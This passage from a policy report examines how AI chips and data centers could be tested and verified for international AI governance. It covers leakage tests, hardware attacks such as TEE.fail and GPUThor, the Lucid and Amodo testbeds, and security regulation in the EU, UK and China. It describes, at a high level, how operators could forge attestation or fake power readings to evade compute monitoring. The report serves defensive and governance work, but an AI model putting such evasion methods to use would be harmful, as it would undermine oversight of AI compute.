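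A pass is therefore easy to misread. *POLARIS* (2025) describes an implementation that stays within the threshold as protected with 99.999% confidence. That percentage comes from the false-alarm rate and doesn't measure how often the test misses a real leak. *Rosita++* interprets a pass more carefully, as meaning only that the test found no leakage with those inputs and that number of recordings. The test also compares only averages, so it can miss a leak that changes only the spread of the measurements. For neural networks, *Beyond TVLA* (2026) instead uses the Anderson-Darling test, which compares whole distributions.

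Failing a leakage test is only weak evidence that an attacker could exploit the leak, and the failure may be a false alarm. At a threshold of 4.5, a recording with 150,000 points in time would produce about one false alarm on average even if the chip leaked nothing, so testers need a higher threshold for long recordings.

The test is most useful to designers. *SPARC* (2026) applies the 4.5 rule to simulations of a processor before anyone manufactures it. The simulation runs with two different keys, and the test identifies the clock cycles in which activity differs between them. Designers can then trace the leak to particular signals and instructions while it's still cheap to fix.

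### Planted flaws and bug bounties

Researchers also build designs with known flaws to test how well laboratories and tools can find them. The results do not directly measure the security of a commercial chip.

Trust-Hub, a public collection supported by the US National Science Foundation, contains circuits with hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a design. A typical Trojan stays inactive until a rare event triggers it, then leaks a key or disables the circuit. Because the Trojans in the collection are public, a detection tool can do well on Trust-Hub and still miss a new one. Most of the circuits are also tiny compared with an H100, which has 80 billion transistors.

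In HACK@DAC, a contest connected with the Design Automation Conference, the organizers plant bugs modeled on real ones in an open-source chip design, and teams compete to find and exploit them. Each contest uses new bugs, which makes it harder to prepare answers in advance. The American nonprofit MITRE provides a common vocabulary for such work in its Common Weakness Enumeration, a list that has covered hardware since 2020 and includes weaknesses such as debug ports without proper access control. Benchmark makers can use the list to state which kinds of weakness they cover, but it doesn't measure how secure any product is.

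Planted flaws could help with mutual recognition. Two governments that doubt each other's laboratories could give both labs the same secretly altered designs and compare how many flaws each lab finds.

A bug bounty tests actual processors. In 2020 DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited outside hackers to attack several experimental processors that had new hardware defenses. More than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours on them and found ten valid vulnerabilities, seven of them critical. Most of the critical ones came from interactions between the hardware, its firmware and the operating system.

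Participants in DARPA's bounty found one vulnerability per 1,300 hours of work. This rate is more informative to a buyer than a pass result alone because it includes the effort spent. Comparing it with the rate from another bounty would still be risky, since the result depends on who takes part and how much they can earn. DARPA's participants also worked remotely, on processors running in Amazon's cloud, so they could not try physical attacks.

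### Cheap physical attacks on host processors

A GPU's confidential computing depends on the host processor's trusted execution environment, which is SGX or TDX on Intel processors and SEV-SNP on AMD processors. In autumn 2025, researchers announced three physical attacks on these environments that use a small device placed between the processor and its memory.

KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, and a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap. The Hacker News (2025) compared the cost and effects of the two. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how members of the WireTap team then attacked servers with the newer DDR5 memory.

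| Attack | What failed | Equipment | Products | Vendors' reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Secrecy and integrity of protected memory | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| WireTap | Secrecy of memory, including attestation keys | About $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail | Secrecy of memory; on Intel also attestation | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Intel and AMD: out of scope |

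TEE.fail matters most for AI. In the earlier example, a company sent the key to its model only after both the host processor and the GPU had passed attestation. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. With that key they could sign reports for an unprotected virtual machine. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. A dishonest operator could use the same methods to pass both checks and receive the company's key without the company seeing anything wrong in the reports.

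The attack also shows how quickly an effort score can go out of date. Earlier research estimated that such equipment cost around $170,000, which falls in ENISA's band from €10,000 to €200,000. At under $1,000, it counts as standard equipment by price alone and adds four fewer points to the score. An equal drop in the price of power-measurement equipment would take the improved TPM from 27 points back to 23, and it would fail again.

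Software cannot fix the underlying weakness. Battering RAM's discoverers confirmed that no software or firmware update can fix it, according to SecurityWeek, and Intel told the TEE.fail team that an update could not change the memory encryption of current processors. Intel (2025) recommends an integrity feature on newer Xeons as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but it declined to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public catalog of vulnerabilities. Intel kept the same position after the TEE.fail attack, according to its *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation.

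The vendors can point out that they never promised this protection. Intel published the limits of its memory encryption in 2021, and Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) notes that threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks. A certificate based on such a threat model would have stayed valid. The security expert Bruce Schneier replied in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against."

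Schneier's objection is right for customers who use confidential computing because they distrust the operator, who can open the server. KU Leuven also names maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as ways for an attacker to reach the motherboard, and says that the attack leaves no trace. Intel advises customers to understand how well a platform is physically protected, and says that owners can identify the machines they control by their certificates. Security therefore depends partly on the building that houses the chip, which no test of the chip can measure.

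### Attacks on GPUs from software

Other attackers need only permission to run programs on a GPU. Rowhammer is a weakness in which rapid, repeated access to one part of a memory chip changes bits in a neighboring part. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it for the first time on an NVIDIA GPU, the RTX A6000 workstation card, and showed that a single changed bit could reduce an AI model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

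The Hacker News (2025) reported that NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error correction, which can slow AI work on this card by up to 10%. AMD's *GPUHammer* also suggested error correction for AMD cards with the same type of memory. The advice was sound against the attacks known at the time.

It held for about 13 months. In August 2026, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presented a much stronger attack on four NVIDIA workstation cards. The paper compared attacks by how many bits per gigabyte they changed on the A6000 with error correction off. GPUHammer had changed 16. Later attacks changed 18 (GeForge), 45 (GPUBreach), 758 (GDDRHammer) and 114,488 (GPUThor). This comparison is probably the nearest thing to a security benchmark for GPUs, because it uses the same model of card and the same unit throughout. The result became about 7,000 times worse without any change to the hardware.

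Lin and colleagues took control of the host computer through an A6000 even with error correction on. They could not try this on the other three models because their cloud provider did not offer error correction on them. They found no changed bits on several other GPUs, including the L4, L40 and A30 data center cards. These GPUs may be immune or may need a more sophisticated attack.

NVIDIA's August notice recommended combining error correction with memory isolation, monitoring of error counts and restrictions on untrusted programs, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. NVIDIA did not call GPUThor out of scope, but there is no patch, and the researchers say a complete solution requires new hardware.

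Vendors and researchers may also disagree about what counts as a security failure. NVIDIA's GH200 combines a host processor with a GPU that operators can divide into partitions for different customers. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) showed that a program in one partition could identify which language model was running in another. The program could also estimate the length of the text being processed to within 4.6 tokens on average (a token is a word or part of a word), though it could not read the text. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but did not consider them a security issue, saying that the leak is coarse and that untrusted customers do not share the NVLink connection. The researchers replied that their attack doesn't require a shared link.

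Some security gaps can be found without an attack. Customers whose models run on several GPUs need to know how the operator has configured the links between those GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that customers on NVIDIA's B300 servers could verify the host processor's evidence and the GPU's secure mode, but that attestation did not yet cover the program that manages the links, its settings or the routing tables in the switches.

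### What an international benchmark would have to settle

Countries would first need a common threat model, because results based on different threat models would not be comparable. The model could list several attackers: another customer on the same chip, an operator who controls all the software, an operator who can attach a device to the memory, and a laboratory that opens the chip package. Every product would need a published result for each attacker. A maker could still decide not to defend against the last two, but the result would then be "not defended". Today the buyer has to find the words "out of scope" in a technical document.

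Each result would also need to state the attack budget. "No key recovered" means little by itself, but it means much more if the testers spent 1,000 expert hours, used €10,000 of equipment and had ten chips to test. For leakage tests, the budget would need to include the number of recordings, because the chip in the example passes with 5,000 and fails with 20,000. Equipment prices should include those on the secondhand market, where the TEE.fail team found its parts.

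Testers could spend part of the budget on a fixed set of attacks that any country can repeat, and the rest on attacks they choose themselves. The fixed set would give comparable results, but chip makers could prepare for it. The attacks testers choose would be closer to what real attackers do, although two good teams might get different results.

Disclosure rules are harder to agree on, because a new attack is valuable to intelligence services. The GPUThor team informed NVIDIA on April 29, 2026, and the company asked for secrecy until August 25. In an international program, a government that found a flaw in a rival's chips would have a reason to keep it secret. If testers told every participating government at once, each would have a usable attack before owners could protect their machines. Flaws like those behind TEE.fail may require new hardware to fix. Testers could publish the score early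 and the method later, but other countries could not check the result in the meantime.

Governments may also want to hide bad scores. *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance*, from the American think tank CSIS, proposes international benchmarks for military AI models and warns that states may not disclose systems that perform poorly. The same could happen with hardware if participants could choose which results to publish. Chipmakers should not be able to veto publication either, since NVIDIA and the PAGE404 researchers disagreed about whether there was a security issue.

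Finally, results would need an expiry date. Intel and AMD responded publicly to Battering RAM, an attack on DDR4 memory, on September 30, 2025, and to TEE.fail, an attack on DDR5, four weeks later on October 28. The Swedish certification body asks evaluators to search vulnerability databases again if 30 days or more have passed since the last search, but a search finds only published vulnerabilities. A reasonable rule might be a full retest every year and an additional one whenever someone publishes a relevant attack.

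Even yearly retests would be a lot of work. ENISA estimates that attack testing at the highest level takes about three person-months for one new smart card chip, and a rack of AI servers contains several kinds of chip. Testers would have to focus on components that hold keys or have changed since the last test.

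## What shared testbeds exist for trusted AI hardware?

Two companies are testing ways to check AI hardware on real servers. Lucid Computing, a startup, has an adversarial testbed at a government-funded research institute in Europe. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a pilot on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. Both projects are small, and neither is a joint effort by several governments. The United Kingdom has shared new security hardware much more widely, though not for AI. From 2019 it paid for prototype boards that companies and universities could try.

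A testbed can reveal problems that certification and benchmarks miss. The laboratory that certified the TPM in the earlier example examined a single chip, and a benchmark would run a fixed set of attacks on a single product. A testbed runs the whole system in a working data center, where jobs crash and restart, technicians replace parts, and a hired attacker looks for the weakest point. A monitoring device that works in the laboratory might raise a false alarm whenever a job restarts, or a technician might connect it to the wrong cable.

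### The Lucid testbed

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project in a cluster that runs jobs for domestic users. Lucid is adding monitoring equipment to two servers with eight H100s each. Every test begins with a claim an operator might want to prove, such as that a cluster only ran finished models and did not train new ones. Lucid chose three kinds of claim for the first round.

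| Claim | Evidence | Possible attack |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | A security card gives the server an identity, and auditors check the server's location against it | Swap the memory chip that stores firmware |
| How they are used | Signed power readings and network statistics, compared with a declared job | Fake the power readings or hide a network connection |
| Which model is loaded | Attestation by the host processor and the GPUs | Forge the attestation |

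Suppose the institute signs a declaration that the servers will spend a week answering users' questions with one particular model. Lucid calls this declaration a Verifiable Job Manifest. The security card starts before the host processor, checks the firmware of the other components and signs readings of the server's power consumption. The trusted execution environments of the host processor and GPUs attest the software and the model. A programmable network card and a device that limits traffic enforce the agreed network restrictions and record traffic statistics, but not the traffic's contents.

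Another computer in the cluster, the Assurance Node, compares all this evidence with the manifest and issues a signed receipt. If someone at the institute trained a different model on Wednesday night, the attestation should change, and the power consumption and traffic would probably not match the declared job. Deleting Wednesday's receipt would leave a visible gap, because a chain of hashes links the receipts.

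Lucid uses overlapping evidence so that one successful attack does not defeat the whole system. An operator who extracted an attestation key, as the TEE.fail team did, could lie about which model was loaded, but would also need power readings and network statistics that matched the lie. Matching them might be easy if the secret model were about the same size as the declared one and did similar work. Lucid has much less overlapping evidence for which model is loaded than for how the chips are used.

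The institute has technical authority over the red team and writes the test plan, which Lucid does not review in advance. Lucid builds the system and repairs what the attackers break. Before testing begins, the two sides agree on publication rules that require them to publish negative results too. This arrangement is stricter than the S.A.F.E. program on both independence and publication.

The institute also operates the cluster, so its staff know the building and the machines as well as a dishonest operator would. This helps the tests, because a dishonest operator is the main opponent such a system has to defeat. But the staff may be reluctant to publish a serious flaw in computers they still use.

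Lucid has set four targets:

- Estimates of computing work from power readings must be within 10% of H100 benchmarks.
- The system must detect an unauthorized change in the GPUs' location.
- It must detect network traffic above approved limits.
- Lucid must fix every vulnerability rated "High" or "Critical" that the test cycle uncovers.

An estimate that is 10% too low would miss the work of 1.6 GPUs in the 16-GPU testbed and 10,000 GPUs in a cluster of 100,000. Random errors would partly cancel out over many servers, but an operator who learned which jobs the estimate undercounts could run those jobs on purpose.

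The two detection targets do not specify a success rate or a time limit, so catching nine out of ten moves, or noticing a move after a week, might count as a success. The repair target refers to CVEs, the entries in the public catalog that omits WireTap and Battering RAM, so a similar physical attack on the testbed might not count, even if it defeated the attestation.

Lucid acknowledges that the project's 16 GPUs are not a frontier cluster and that nobody has worked out how to extend the system to 100,000 GPUs. The hardest parts would be handling the number of monitoring devices in the network and making sure that workers install them all correctly. The system cannot detect computers that the operator has not declared, and it limits and measures side channels but does not eliminate them. Lucid also says that the result will not be good enough for a treaty.

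The testbed was operating by the second half of 2026, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. At the end of the project, Lucid plans to publish an open reference design, the manifest and receipt formats, installation documents, and the red team's methods and results. Other countries could reuse the methods even if the red team defeated the design.

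### Amodo's pilot and progress grades

Amodo's pilot uses network taps, which copy the traffic between machines, and recomputation, in which another computer repeats some of the work to see whether the results match. An operator could still hide an undeclared model in unused memory, so Amodo has measured how quickly a server can wipe its memory and prove it has done so.

In the procedure described in Amodo's *Memory Wipes*, the inspector sends the server a short random number, and the server uses it to calculate enough further numbers to fill its memory. Each number depends on earlier ones. The inspector then asks for the contents of random locations and allows very little time for each answer, one millisecond in Amodo's calculations. In that time, the host processor can compute about 40,900 hashes, but recalculating a missing number would take at least 65,536. A server that keeps answering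 correctly must have stored the numbers, which leaves almost no room for a hidden model.

The time needed to fill the memory is *t* = *N*/*r*, where *N* is the number of hashes, most of them intermediate steps that the server discards, and *r* is the number the processor computes per second. Filling 130 gibibytes with one large calculation requires 9.1 trillion hashes. At 40.9 million hashes per second, the wipe takes more than 61 hours. Amodo greatly shortened this by dividing the memory into small pieces, each with a calculation just long enough to exceed the time limit. Based on its measurements with H200s, it estimates that a compute tray with NVIDIA's newer GB200 chips would need 43 minutes.

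Disks are much slower. Amodo's test drive was supposed to write 4,000 megabytes per second, but it slowed sharply after about 12 gibibytes and averaged only 160 mebibytes per second over a full terabyte. At that speed, wiping the 15 terabytes of storage in a GB200 system would take more than a day. Amodo had to correct its first published wipe times because the calculation left out part of a security requirement. A second team with access to the same machine might have found the mistake earlier.

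Amodo also grades the field's progress in its Verification SitRep. According to Lucid, the grades apply to the components of a recomputation system:

| Grade | Components |
|---|---|
| Significant progress | The basic algorithms |
| Not on track | Security of the computers that repeat the work; reporting of results; checks that workers installed the taps correctly; physical security and audits |
| Not started | Red-team attacks on recomputation |

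The algorithms are further along because a few researchers can test them on ordinary computers, whereas testing most other components requires a building, staff and someone willing to give attackers access. Lucid plans to build a recomputation system quickly and have a red team attack it within its 18 months.

Amodo and Lucid both have an interest in showing that the field needs more of the work they do. But *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, also found that the tools were not ready to deploy. According to the survey, a treaty to pause training today would probably require countries to shut down data centers and rely on inspectors and satellites.

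### The UK's Morello boards

The UK's Digital Security by Design program tried to move CHERI, a security technology from the University of Cambridge, out of the laboratory and into products. Many attacks make a program read or write outside the memory it is supposed to use. CHERI attaches limits to each memory address a program handles, and the processor blocks any access beyond them. The chip designer Arm built a high-performance prototype called Morello. Google, Microsoft and the Ministry of Defence were among the program's partners, according to Goodacre (2024).

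The boards went to a wide range of users. UKTIN's *Digital security by design* describes a Technology Access Programme that let developers and organizations experiment with them. Digital Catapult, which ran it, reports that one participant, CAN-PHANTOM, tested whether CHERI could detect and prevent memory errors that let attackers crash or take over a system. Another, Sensor IT, was allowed to keep its board and continue experimenting. The program also organized government missions abroad, which helped distribute boards in the United States and Australia.

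UKRI's *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025), from the UK's national research funding agency, says that the funded projects showed CHERI could mitigate 70% of known memory safety vulnerabilities, and that memory safety problems make up around 70% of all reported vulnerabilities. Together, these figures imply that CHERI could mitigate about half of all reported vulnerabilities (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). An earlier UKRI report (2025) cites theoretical studies that put the share at around two-thirds of the vulnerabilities that had led to software patches. Either share would be a large improvement, but the 70% figure is not the share of all attacks that the boards can stop.

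In a survey of users, 80% rated Morello positively for possible use in future products, but the program missed its target of 200 companies with a positive assessment. By July 2025, no product with the technology was on the market.

The original plan was for Arm to include CHERI in a standard design, from which it would spread to phones. UKRI concluded that this was unlikely in the medium term unless a major supplier demanded it, because adapting all the existing software would take too much work. The program had more success with small processors for embedded devices. It paid for simpler test boards, and three companies announced CHERI processors for sale in 2025.

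AI hardware could run into the same problem. A new chip with excellent verification features would be of little use if cloud companies had to rewrite their software for it. Lucid avoids much of this work by adding equipment to existing servers, but it keeps the H100's weaknesses. An international program could run early attacks on retrofitted servers and distribute prototypes of new hardware to find out how much software they break.

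### What an international testbed would need

The host country's government controls who enters a testbed, and its courts could order the staff to hand over data or keep a result secret. A second, identical testbed in another country would reduce this power, because a government that doubted a result could repeat the attack there. At about $30,000 per H100, the chips for a copy of Lucid's testbed would cost around $480,000. Trained staff, monitoring equipment and replacements for destroyed chips would add much more, but the total would still be small for a group of governments.

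Access to advanced AI chips is harder to arrange because the United States controls their export and can attach conditions. For example, Alvarez & Marsal discloses in *Verifying The Stack* (2026) that the US Commerce Department approved it as the outside security consultant for GPUs at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia. A foreign testbed might have to accept similar supervision.

A testbed also needs permissions that an ordinary data center does not, because its staff want to open, probe and sometimes destroy chips. US rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. The license should therefore specify which nationalities may work on the machines and what that work may include. Otherwise the US government could exclude a team after seeing its test plan.

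NVIDIA and other makers will not want to give their circuit designs to testers from several countries. The testers could treat the GPU as a closed product and require full designs only for the small devices around it, such as Lucid's security card or Amodo's taps. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a June 2026 working paper, proposes a similar division between fast, complex hardware and minimal devices that perform the critical security tasks. With this division, the parties do not need a chip they all trust.

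If a maker shares confidential documents, every attacking team should receive the same ones. Otherwise a team with the documents might succeed where an equally skilled team without them failed, and their results would not be comparable.

Each participating government should be able to nominate attackers, and neither the builder nor the host should be able to veto the test plan. Finding enough independent attackers may be difficult. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes those working on the technology as a small group of engineers. A red team drawn from that group could be testing the work of friends or future employers. Specialists who attack payment terminals and smart cards would be more independent, though they would need time to learn how AI servers work.

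The participants should also agree before the first test on who owns the findings. Each government could hold a full copy of the measurements so that the host could not alter or withhold them. If a vulnerability must stay secret until the maker fixes it, the testers could immediately publish a hash of their report. The hash would not reveal the attack, but once the report came out, other countries could check that nobody had rewritten it. The secrecy would need a fixed end date that neither the maker nor any single government could extend.

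### Who would pay

A testbed funded by chipmakers would have the same conflict of interest as certification. Several groups have proposed public funding instead. Harack (2025) argues in *Verification for International AI Governance* that near-term research and government policy could make later agreements easier by reducing their cost and the security concerns they raise.

IFP, an American think tank, proposes a three-year public research program costing about $30 million. The program would give AI chips a separate processor that could prove how they are used. A protective enclosure would respond to tampering by erasing the chip's secrets and disabling the chip. The money could go to competing teams, as in DARPA's programs, or to a single new nonprofit. IFP wants the work to be open so that outsiders can examine it and learn to trust it. Industry would take over once a prototype worked in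 realistic conditions.

IFP argues that companies will not build this technology in time without public support, because none of them has the right combination of skills, resources and incentives. The British experience supports the case for public funding but suggests that IFP's schedule is optimistic. The UK government provided £70 million for Digital Security by Design, well over twice IFP's $30 million budget, and six years later customers still could not buy a product. The British program had a wider task, though, including a complete prototype processor and grants to many universities and companies. IFP's budget may be enough for a convincing prototype, but someone would still have to persuade chipmakers to adopt it.

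*Strengthening AI trustworthiness*, by the European think tank CFG, recommends that the EU invest in hardware mechanisms for AI governance and demonstrate them in secure European data centers. It suggests that a proposed joint laboratory, a "CERN for AI", could do the research. CFG concedes that attackers may find ways around the mechanisms and that there will be little demand unless international rules require them. Its estimate of a €13 billion to €75 billion market by 2034 assumes that the mechanisms capture 1% to 6% of projected GPU sales, a share that could be close to zero without such rules.

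The UK has made the clearest government commitment. Besides the £70 million, Digital Security by Design obtained £30 million from other parts of government and more than £238 million in private co-investment. In the United States, DARPA paid for the 2020 bug bounty on experimental processors. According to Amodo, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development. A European government funds the institute that hosts Lucid's testbed, but Lucid did not name the country or the amount in its announcement. The EU's InvestAI initiative is meant to mobilize €200 billion, including €20 billion for very large AI data centers. IFP's whole program would cost less than 0.2% of that €20 billion.

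## What do secure-by-design rules require in critical infrastructure?

A chipmaker can usually choose whether to seek a certificate or let a red team attack its products. It has less choice when the customer runs critical infrastructure, which provides essential services such as electricity and water. The EU has made basic security a legal condition for selling almost any digital product there, and the full rules are due to apply from December 2027. The United Kingdom mainly regulates the companies that provide essential services. China also regulates such companies and reviews what they buy.

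### The joint guidance of 2023

Secure by design means that manufacturers build in security from the start instead of leaving it to customers. The best-known statement of the principle is *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with two other US agencies and the cybersecurity authorities of Australia, Canada, the UK, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. According to CISA, eight more foreign agencies signed a revised version that October. The agencies want manufacturers to take responsibility for their customers' security, be open about flaws, and make security a matter for top management.

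The guidance addresses software makers, but it also applies to firmware, which is a kind of software. A server maker who followed it would first give each unit's baseboard management controller, which lets staff control the machine remotely, a unique password. These controllers often used to have the same factory password on every unit, so anyone who read the manual could try it. The controller should also reject any update without a valid signature.

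Memory safety takes longer. Older languages such as C do not prevent memory errors, so the agencies recommended languages that do, such as Rust. Caliptra's developers wrote its firmware in Rust. The agencies also mentioned CHERI, the technology on the UK's Morello boards. Rewriting old firmware is expensive, so a maker might begin with the parts that handle keys or receive data from the network.

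Makers should also disclose flaws publicly and give customers a list of the software components in each product. Such a list would have helped server owners in March 2025, when the security firm Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, management firmware that the company AMI supplies to several server makers. An attacker who could reach a server's management controller over a network could bypass the login and take over the server. Owners had to find out who had written their controllers' firmware, which they could not tell from the server's brand. Three months after the disclosure, CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers were already using.

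None of this advice was binding. In 2024 CISA started a voluntary pledge with seven goals. At the launch 68 companies signed it, but it covered business software, not physical products. Two advisers who had led the work left the agency in April 2025. By then the EU had turned much of the same advice into law.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to hardware and software sold in the EU, wherever the maker is based. *The CRA; Annexes I–VIII*, from cyberresilienceact.eu, lists the Act's essential requirements in two parts, one for the product and one for how the maker handles vulnerabilities.

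The maker must first assess the risks of the product's intended and foreseeable use. When the product reaches the market, it must have secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. It must control access, protect data and programs against unauthorized changes, expose as few interfaces as possible, record security-relevant activity and accept security updates. After the sale, the maker must fix flaws without delay and publish information about them once a fix is available. The maker must also keep a machine-readable list of at least the main software components and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years.

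Much depends on the act's definition of an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could use effectively "under practical operational conditions". Intel and AMD treat attacks like TEE.fail, which need a device attached to the server's memory, as out of scope. A regulator could agree if the server is in its owner's locked room. But if the maker advertises confidential computing as protection against the operator, the operator's access to the motherboard seems to be a practical condition. Under the act, makers first judge this in their own risk assessments, so two makers might reach different conclusions about similar chips.

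The amount of outside checking depends on the product's class.

| Class | Examples | How the maker shows conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Most complete servers | Assesses the product itself |
| Important, class I | Network cards; operating systems; processors with security-related functions | Assesses the product itself if it fully applies recognized EU standards or holds a suitable EU certificate; otherwise hires an independent assessor |
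| Important, class II | Tamper-resistant processors and microcontrollers; hypervisors; firewalls | Hires an independent assessor or obtains an EU certificate at "substantial" or above |
| Critical | Smart cards and secure elements; devices in protective housings | Same as class II, unless the Commission makes a certificate compulsory |

EU law lists tamper-resistant chips in class II (Springlex, 2024), and an implementing regulation of December 2025 describes the product categories in more detail (Springlex, 2025). The list does not name GPUs. A product's class depends on its "core functionality", so a GPU maker could argue that a GPU's core function is calculation, even though the chip contains a root of trust. A regulator could answer that confidential computing makes the GPU a processor with security-related functions, and therefore class I.

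The TPM from the earlier example is easier to classify, because a chip built to withstand skilled physical attack probably counts as a secure element. iTeh, a distributor of standards, describes a planned standard for secure elements that would rely on evaluation under the EUCC. The chipmaker could then use its existing certificate for much of the compliance work.

A server does not become a critical product just because it contains a critical chip. Its maker must check the components it buys but can still do its own assessment of the complete server. As a result, an independent laboratory might examine a TPM that costs a few euros while nobody outside the company examines the AI server that contains it.

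Since September 11, 2026, the act has required makers to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability in their products that attackers are exploiting, including in products already on the market. They must send a warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For a vulnerability, they must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go through one platform to a national response team and to ENISA. The remaining duties apply from December 11, 2027, and a maker who breaks the main ones risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

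### EU rules for operators and their suppliers

A well-built server is still vulnerable if its owner connects the management controller to the internet. The EU's second Network and Information Security Directive, NIS2, therefore regulates operators. It covers medium-sized and large companies in energy, digital infrastructure and other sectors, including data center service providers. They must analyze risks, control access, prepare for outages and consider their suppliers' security. Senior managers must approve these measures and can be liable for failures.

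After a significant incident, the operator must send a warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. For data center providers, a 2024 regulation counts compromised physical access as a significant incident, even if every machine keeps running. Including physical access is valuable for AI hardware because an intruder with a memory probe may leave no trace in the server's logs. The reporting requirement is less useful if the operator is the attacker, since the operator writes the report.

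NIS2 does not treat a company's in-house data center as a data center service. An AI developer that trains models only on its own machines may therefore be exempt from these duties, while a company that rents data center space to a small competitor has to comply.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, member states may not add technical requirements for putting a product on the market, but they may add requirements for its use by essential companies. They may also restrict suppliers for "non-technical factors", such as a foreign government's influence over the maker. A server can therefore be legal to sell throughout the EU, while a grid operator in a particular country is barred from using it.

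In January 2026 the European Commission proposed EU-wide rules on high-risk suppliers as part of a revised Cybersecurity Act. After a joint risk assessment, the Commission could designate such suppliers and restrict their equipment, according to eucrim's *Commission Proposes Reform of the Cybersecurity Act*. Companies under NIS2 would have to keep these suppliers' components out of their key computer systems and phase out any already there. Mondaq's *European Commission announces new cybersecurity package including proposed amendments* puts the maximum fine at 7% of worldwide turnover, more than three times the 2% maximum for essential companies under NIS2.

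The Commission also wanted the power to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks. EU governments have abandoned that part because they fear economic retaliation from China, according to a Politico report cited in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* (Kitson, 2026). The governments would still let regulators ban or remove individual companies' equipment.

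Mobile networks face the most specific deadline. The proposal gives operators at most 36 months to remove listed suppliers' components from key systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). EU governments want a more flexible deadline that reflects the risk and the available alternatives (Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*). The European Parliament must still agree to a final text. DLA Piper's *EU Commission looks to strengthen EU cybersecurity resilience and capabilities* (2026) expected adoption in late 2026 or, more likely, 2027.

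### The United Kingdom

The UK government designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024 (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, *Data centres*, 2026). The designation mainly brought government support and did not create security duties.

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would regulate data centers as an essential service. It would cover data centers whose computing equipment is rated at 1 megawatt or more, or 10 megawatts or more if a company runs the data center only for itself. An eight-GPU H100 server draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, so the thresholds correspond to roughly 780 and 7,800 H100s. A large AI developer's own data center would therefore be covered in Britain, though it falls outside the data center category in the EU's NIS2 directive.

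Operators would have to report serious incidents within 24 hours and again within 72 hours, and tell affected customers. The bill is close to becoming law. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, 2026, and the Lords were due to return to the bill on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The duties will start some time after the bill becomes law, because the government must first write detailed regulations and codes of practice (Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres*).

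In August 2026 the UK government proposed adding powers over suppliers. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, reports that a minister could order a data center or energy company to stop buying from a supplier, or to disable or remove equipment already installed. The government would normally have to name the company receiving the order, but not the supplier. It could also forbid the company to discuss the order.

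DCMS's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a government memorandum, describes a voluntary referral scheme in which companies could ask for a decision before buying. Ministers could later make referral compulsory through regulations.

British law requires much less of server makers than EU law does. A 2022 act bans shared default passwords on consumer devices, but the UK has no general equivalent of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act for servers, so an operator who wants a list of a server's components has to negotiate for it.

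### China

China already requires the kind of review that British ministers want to keep in reserve. Its rules on critical information infrastructure, in force since September 2021, cover energy, transport, finance and other sectors. Government departments decide which operators belong to each sector, and those operators must run a dedicated security office, check the backgrounds of key staff, have their systems tested every year and prioritise "secure and trustworthy" products.

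In China, critical infrastructure operators must apply to the Cybersecurity Review Office, part of the country's internet regulator, if a purchase might affect national security. The current Cybersecurity Review Measures took effect in February 2022 and explicitly mention high-performance computers and servers. The reviewers consider whether someone could use the product to control or disrupt the infrastructure, and whether political, diplomatic or trade disputes could interrupt the supply.

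The supplier must promise in the purchase contract not to take users' data illegally, control their equipment illegally, or stop deliveries or technical support without good reason. An American maker of AI servers can promise the first two. It cannot safely promise continued supply, because the US government may change its export rules at any time, which better firmware cannot prevent.

A review can take 145 working days, or 29 weeks, before any extension. The office has 10 working days to decide whether a review is necessary and 30 for a preliminary review. Other agencies then have 15 to respond, and if they disagree, a special review normally takes up to 90 more.

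The best-known review of a foreign chipmaker ended in May 2023, when the regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from the American memory maker Micron. It said Micron's products had serious security problems but published no technical details. Without those details, Micron's other customers could not tell whether their own machines were affected, and foreign laboratories could not check the finding.

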